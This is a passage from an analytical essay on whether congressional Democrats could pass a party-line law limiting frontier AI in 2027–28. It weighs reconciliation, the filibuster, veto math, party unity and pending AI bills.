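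An outright federal ban on state AI laws would also need 60 Senate votes, because it has no direct budget effect. If Democrats ended the filibuster to pass a limit on frontier AI, state laws would lose that protection, and a later Republican majority could override them and repeal the limit with 51 votes.

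## Whether the votes for a party-line AI law exist

Most of a majority party's priorities in Congress either fail or pass with help from the other party. In *The Limits of Party* (2020), James Curry and Frances Lee tracked the policy goals that majority-party leaders set at the start of each Congress from 1985 to 2018, roughly 250 in all. The parties failed outright on about half. When they succeeded, they usually had votes from most of the minority party in at least one chamber and the backing of at least one of its top leaders. By that count, majority parties enacted fewer than a quarter of their goals over the other party's opposition.

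This count includes failures, which a list of famous party-line laws leaves out. Majorities have become much more cohesive since the 1980s, but Curry and Lee found that recent ones failed somewhat more often than earlier ones, which suggests that party unity helps less than one might expect.

The figures stop in 2018, however, and Congress has since passed four large party-line reconciliation bills. The share of goals that a party enacts alone has probably risen, but four bills can't have raised it much.

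Curry and Lee also argue that, under unified government, disagreement within the majority party has blocked more of its goals than the filibuster has. The 2017 attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act, for example, needed only a simple majority and still failed. If they are right, an AI bill that avoids the 60-vote threshold still faces the larger obstacle of disagreement within the majority party.

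### Two ways to count gridlock

Political scientists disagree about how much party control matters. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), David Mayhew counted 267 important laws that Congress enacted from 1946 to 1990. Congress passed about 12.8 per two-year term under unified government and 11.7 under divided government. Mayhew concluded that major laws pass at about the same rate under both.

Sarah Binder objected that a count of laws doesn't measure how many problems Congress faced. She used unsigned editorials in the New York Times to list the main issues of each Congress, then calculated the share that Congress left unresolved. In *Polarized We Govern?* (2014), she found that this share had trended upward since the late 1940s and reached nearly three-quarters of the most prominent issues in 2011–12. She also found that gridlock is worse when the parties are further apart and when the House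 and Senate disagree, and somewhat better under unified government.

Binder's measure fits the stall argument better because it counts failures. But it depends on what one newspaper's editors thought important, and it counts weak and strong laws as equal successes. Mayhew's finding comes mostly from decades before the parties sorted by ideology, so it is a poor guide to Congress today. Still, it is a reason not to assume that divided government produces nothing.

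### The Republican budget bills of 2026

Republicans had unified government in 2025 and 2026 and tried to use reconciliation three times. The first attempt produced the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The second was a bill of about $70 billion to fund immigration enforcement for the rest of Trump's term. After federal agents killed two US citizens in Minneapolis, Democrats had refused to fund the agencies without new restrictions. Reconciliation let Republicans provide the money without accepting any restrictions.

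The Senate passed the Republican immigration funding bill 52 to 47 in early June, and the House cleared it 214 to 212 on June 9, according to The Spokesman-Review's *GOP immigration funding bill clears House, heads to Trump*. Lisa Murkowski was the only Republican senator to vote no, as Ferris reports in *Republicans send $70 billion in ICE and border patrol funding to Trump’s desk* (2026).

The final votes make the party look more united than it was. Several Republican senators held up the bill over a $1.8 billion Justice Department fund that critics expected to pay Trump's allies, and the administration shelved the fund. Republicans also dropped $1 billion for White House security. In the House, leaders kept one procedural vote open for about 45 minutes while they bargained with conservatives, who wanted a vote on a separate bill tightening immigration law. One of them, Keith Self of Texas,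 complained that the party was paying for enforcement but "we haven't codified anything into law." AI advocates would face the same limit, because a budget bill can fund an agency much more easily than it can change the rules the agency enforces.

Republicans' third attempt at a party-line budget bill stalled in the Senate. In June, Senate Republican leader John Thune doubted he could "get 51 for anything in the Senate, or 50 these days," according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP cool to House push for third party-line budget bill*. The House adopted a budget resolution in July for a package of about $95 billion, mostly for defense, intelligence and farm aid. It included $10 billion for voter ID measures, an amount the Senate's version doubled. Roll Call's *Republicans punt budget for reconciliation package into the fall* (2026) reports that Senate leaders canceled a vote on their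 version on August 7 because they lacked the votes.

The dispute over that resolution shows a tradeoff that any AI provision would face. To avoid challenges over committee jurisdiction, the Senate version instructed 11 committees. The House version instructed only four, because leaders feared a larger bill would lose votes. Each added committee also widens the range of germane amendments, which gives the minority more chances to force awkward votes. Instructing a committee with authority over AI would have that effect even before any AI policy was written.

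After losing the November election, Republicans tried again to pass a reconciliation bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks before the new Congress takes over. Trump wanted $350 billion for defense. Jodey Arrington, the House Budget chairman, said the plan could not pass the House without offsetting spending cuts. He also said Senate Republicans feared that cutting health spending would open the way to amendments undoing their 2025 Medicaid cuts, as Santaliz reports in *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (2026). Nine House Republicans missed every vote in the week of November 16, enough to cost the party its working majority on the floor, according to Rosenberg (2026), in *Republican Hopes Fade for Passing Major Lame-Duck Priorities*. By early December, Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance.

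A bipartisan bill did better in the same weeks. According to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026), the House passed an overhaul of environmental permitting by 249 to 176 on December 1 and sent it to Trump, with support from 46 House Democrats and 15 Senate Democrats. Manchin had failed to pass permitting reform four years earlier.

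Since 2017, parties with unified government have made seven serious attempts to pass a reconciliation bill. Five got a bill through Congress: the tax cut of 2017, the pandemic relief of 2021, the Inflation Reduction Act after its larger predecessor collapsed, and the Republican bills of 2025 and 2026. The health care repeal of 2017 failed, and the third Republican bill of this Congress has stalled. That success rate is much higher than the one Curry and Lee found.

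But they counted individual goals, while this tally counts whole bills. Party leaders use reconciliation for what they want most, then remove whatever threatens the bill's majority. Democrats lost their child care and paid leave plans in 2022 and still count that year as a success. In 2025, Congress passed a bill after dropping its proposed ban on state AI laws. A single AI provision therefore likely has odds closer to those of an individual goal than to those of a whole tax bill.

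### What 56 and 260 seats can do

When the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 260 House seats, their largest House majority in more than three decades. They reached 260 on December 3, when a recount in southern Minnesota confirmed a 317-vote win (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). Republicans have 173. The last two seats, both in Louisiana, go to run-offs on December 12 (Yoon, 2026, *Democrats win 260th House seat with another upset victory*).

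The table assumes that every member votes and that every Democrat votes yes.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats have | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | None |
| Pass a reconciliation bill in the Senate | 51 | 56 | None |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 of 173 |

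If Democrats win both run-offs, they will need 28 House Republicans to override a veto, rather than 30. Either way, they will need about one in six House Republicans and one in four Senate Republicans.

Trump has promised to use the veto, though he added in an interview published the day before the election that "at some point we'll probably make deals," according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026).

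With a hostile president, the 60-vote threshold hardly matters. A bill would need 67 senators to survive a veto, more than enough to end a filibuster. A bill that Trump was happy to sign would probably attract four Republican senators. Reconciliation is therefore useful to Democrats in 2027 and 2028 only for bills that Trump would sign as part of a bargain but that almost no Republican senator would vote for.

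Such bargains are possible because Congress must fund the government every year and raise the limit on federal borrowing from time to time, and a party that controls both chambers can demand something in return. Before the election, Republicans were considering a year-end increase in the borrowing limit to keep Democrats from using a later deadline this way, according to WilmerHale's *Lame Duck, High Stakes* (2026). That increase was supposed to be the central provision of the reconciliation bill that has now stalled.

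Democrats seem unlikely to use this leverage on AI. Their plan for the first 100 days includes votes to reverse the Medicaid cuts and restore expired health insurance credits, according to CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992*. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, listed affordability, health care and immigration when CBS asked him about the new majority. Voters might want more action on AI. Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll, more than half said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. But in a separate Associated Press survey, more voters called the cost of living and corruption crucial than called AI data centers crucial.

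Democrats can't control both Congress and the presidency before January 20, 2029, when Trump's term ends. If he left office early, Vice President JD Vance would succeed him and could veto the same bills. Democrats would have to win the presidency in 2028 and keep both chambers. Their House majority depends partly on districts like the one in southern Minnesota that Trump carried by 12 points in 2024. Their Senate majority is a little more secure, because most senators elected in November 2026 serve until January 2033.

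### How united Democrats are on AI

A party-line law needs almost unanimous support from the majority party. Democrats would need 51 of their 56 senators (91 percent) and 218 of their 260 House members (84 percent).

They are far from that on AI, judging by what members say in public. In June 2026 NOTUS, a Washington news site, published a survey that sorted more than 250 members of Congress by their statements and the bills they had sponsored. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans seemed generally positive about AI, while nearly 60 percent of the Democrats seemed generally critical. In each party, fewer than 15 percent took the opposite side from most of their colleagues, and the rest were mixed.

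AI has recently become a modestly polarized issue in Congress. In 2024 House leaders appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, who agreed on 85 recommendations. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, blames the change partly on Trump, whose hands-off approach at the start of his term "really set things back in Congress."

Anusha Mathur calls her survey's method subjective, and about half of Congress had said too little to classify. A member can also criticize AI without supporting any limit on it. The most telling result came when she asked members to check their labels. She had first put a dozen more Democrats in the critical group, but moved them after their offices objected, often anxiously. Dave Min of California had warned that AI could lead to "a revolution on our hands," then sent a statement that also praised the innovation it was unleashing. Only one Republican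 office asked for a change, saying its member was more positive about AI than she had assumed.

Some of this caution comes from worry about losing to China. Most of the Democrats Mathur interviewed said they wanted to protect consumers rather than hold companies back. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution pointed to the AI industry's heavy spending on the 2026 elections.

Members' votes on the permitting bill are a check on these statements. Fifteen of the 47 senators in the Democratic caucus voted for the bill, which its supporters expect to speed the construction of data centers, power plants, pipelines and mines. The bill was mainly about energy, so the vote is little evidence of how senators would vote on frontier models. But a party that can lose only five senators would have trouble stopping data centers when 15 have just voted for a bill expected to speed their construction.

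The new senators make unity harder to predict. Democrats won seats in Texas, Kansas, Iowa, South Carolina and Ohio, all states that Trump carried in 2024. In 2009 and 2010 the party had a similar spread of senators and could not unite them behind a carbon cap. AI may be different, because few of these states depend on AI companies as West Virginia depended on coal. Yoon quotes Blois Olson, a former Democratic consultant in Minnesota, on the anger of farmers who can't afford diesel while people in tech get rich. This suggests that a rural Democrat could attack the industry without losing votes at home. However, data centers bring construction work and tax revenue to some of the same places, and nobody has yet asked these senators to vote on a limit.

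### The bills that Democrats have to unite around

Congressional Democrats have not settled on one approach to AI. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found lawmakers "all over the map" in September, even within their own parties. Only some of the main bills contain a binding limit.

**The FRONTIER Act.** Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, began their partnership with a draft AI framework, released in June 2026, that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. The House Democrats' commission on AI, led by Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, announced the same day that it could not support a draft that did "not meet the enormity of the moment," according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The AFL-CIO, the country's largest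 federation of unions, opposed the ban on state laws, and so did the American Civil Liberties Union and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

Republican leaders were not enthusiastic either. Steve Scalise, then the House majority leader, wanted to block state laws but said he would look to Brett Guthrie's committee for a bill rather than to Obernolte.

Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would leave stricter state laws in place, which addresses the main Democratic complaint but is also the change most likely to lose her Obernolte's support. The new version has audit and disclosure rules and would expand the reporting of safety incidents. These would be legal duties, but nothing in the reported text would cap training or require approval before release. If Trahan goes ahead without Obernolte, Democrats will have a party-line bill without the kind of limit that advocates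 of a party-line strategy usually want.

Bernie Sanders's **AI Data Center Moratorium Act** would pause the construction of AI data centers. The ban would be a binding limit, but on buildings rather than models. Developers could keep training in the data centers they already have, so the pause would slow them only as they ran out of capacity. Unusually, ordinary voters in both parties mostly oppose data centers near their homes, while their representatives in Congress divide along party lines. The ban itself would neither raise nor spend federal money, so it would almost certainly fail the Byrd rule and need 60 votes.

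Sanders also announced a plan in June for the federal government to take a 50 percent stake in major AI companies. The government would get voting shares and half the seats on each board, which he says would let it block decisions that hurt the public. A company could not release a model that its own board had voted down, so the plan could limit developers more than any disclosure rule. But it would do so only if the government's directors chose to object, and Trump would currently nominate them. Trump said the same week that he was interested in giving the public a share of AI companies, but a share of the profits would not by itself give the government control over releases.

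Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in the Senate in September 2025. It would set up a testing program in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over information about their models, and they could not release a model unless they complied. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

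This is a binding but fairly narrow limit on release. The developer must submit to the tests, but the bill doesn't require the model to pass them. It would also have the department draft a permanent oversight system for Congress to consider. Of the three bills, this one most directly restricts the release of frontier models, and its lead sponsor is a Republican.

All three bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats also disagree about who should handle them. Jeffries has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their authority, according to Lau and colleagues. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee with the House and then lost the leadership race to Chuck Schumer, who has taken no position. Lieu promised in June that his commission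 would give Jeffries its own framework by the end of the year.

### What a party-line push could cost

In 2022 Democrats gave up nothing by passing a climate bill alone, because no Republican senator was going to vote for one. AI bills do have Republican supporters, including Hawley and Obernolte, who have put their names to major ones. Nathaniel Moran of Texas co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety, which has more than two dozen members from both parties. A Democratic campaign against a Republican president over AI might push these Republicans away, as Democratic ownership of climate policy made it politically damaging for Republicans like John McCain to keep supporting a carbon cap.

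If the share of Republicans critical of AI in the NOTUS survey held among the 44 who will sit in the Senate, at most six would be critical. Democrats need four Republican votes to end a filibuster, so six would be enough for that, but well short of the 11 needed to override a veto. This estimate is crude, since the survey covers both chambers of the old Congress and Republicans who criticize AI might not vote to limit it. Winning 60 votes with Republican support looks difficult but not hopeless, and a few angry defections would put it out of reach.

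People who favor a party-line push reply that these Republicans have not yet delivered any limits on frontier AI, and that losing their support would do little harm if it never leads to a law. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a licensing system for powerful AI models in 2023, and Congress has not enacted it or their later testing bill. The 2024 task force's agreements did not lead to a federal law on frontier AI either. The best-known bipartisan success, the Take It Down Act, passed the House by 409 to 2, but it deals with intimate images published without consent.

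The reply has some force, but three years is not very long for a major law. Bipartisan work is also further along on the related subject of chip exports. In November lawmakers from both parties tried to attach export limits to the annual defense bill, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced AI chips to China, and House leaders of both parties supported adding restrictions. Disputes over spending and the war with Iran now threaten the bill. Even if it passes, its limits would bind companies that sell chips to China rather than American developers that train models. But the bipartisan effort is a reason to doubt that Republicans will reject every binding rule connected with AI.

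Cooperation can survive a party-line fight, as it did with the CHIPS Act in 2022. The permitting bill also passed six months after Republicans used reconciliation for immigration. But in both cases, the party-line bill and the bipartisan one covered different subjects. Trahan's trouble with Obernolte is a closer parallel, because the partisan and bipartisan versions of her bill concern the same models and companies.

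Timing is another reason for Democrats to wait. A party-line bill that Trump opposes can't become law in 2027 or 2028, and pushing one would risk losing their Republican allies. Democrats could still gain from the attempt, such as by testing the text and recording which senators object, and prepared text did help the Inflation Reduction Act pass quickly in 2022. But they could write and test a bill just as well with Hawley or Obernolte as a sponsor. Even if Democrats win unified government in 2029, a duty like the one in Hawley's bill will still need Republican votes if they have fewer than 60 senators and keep the filibuster.
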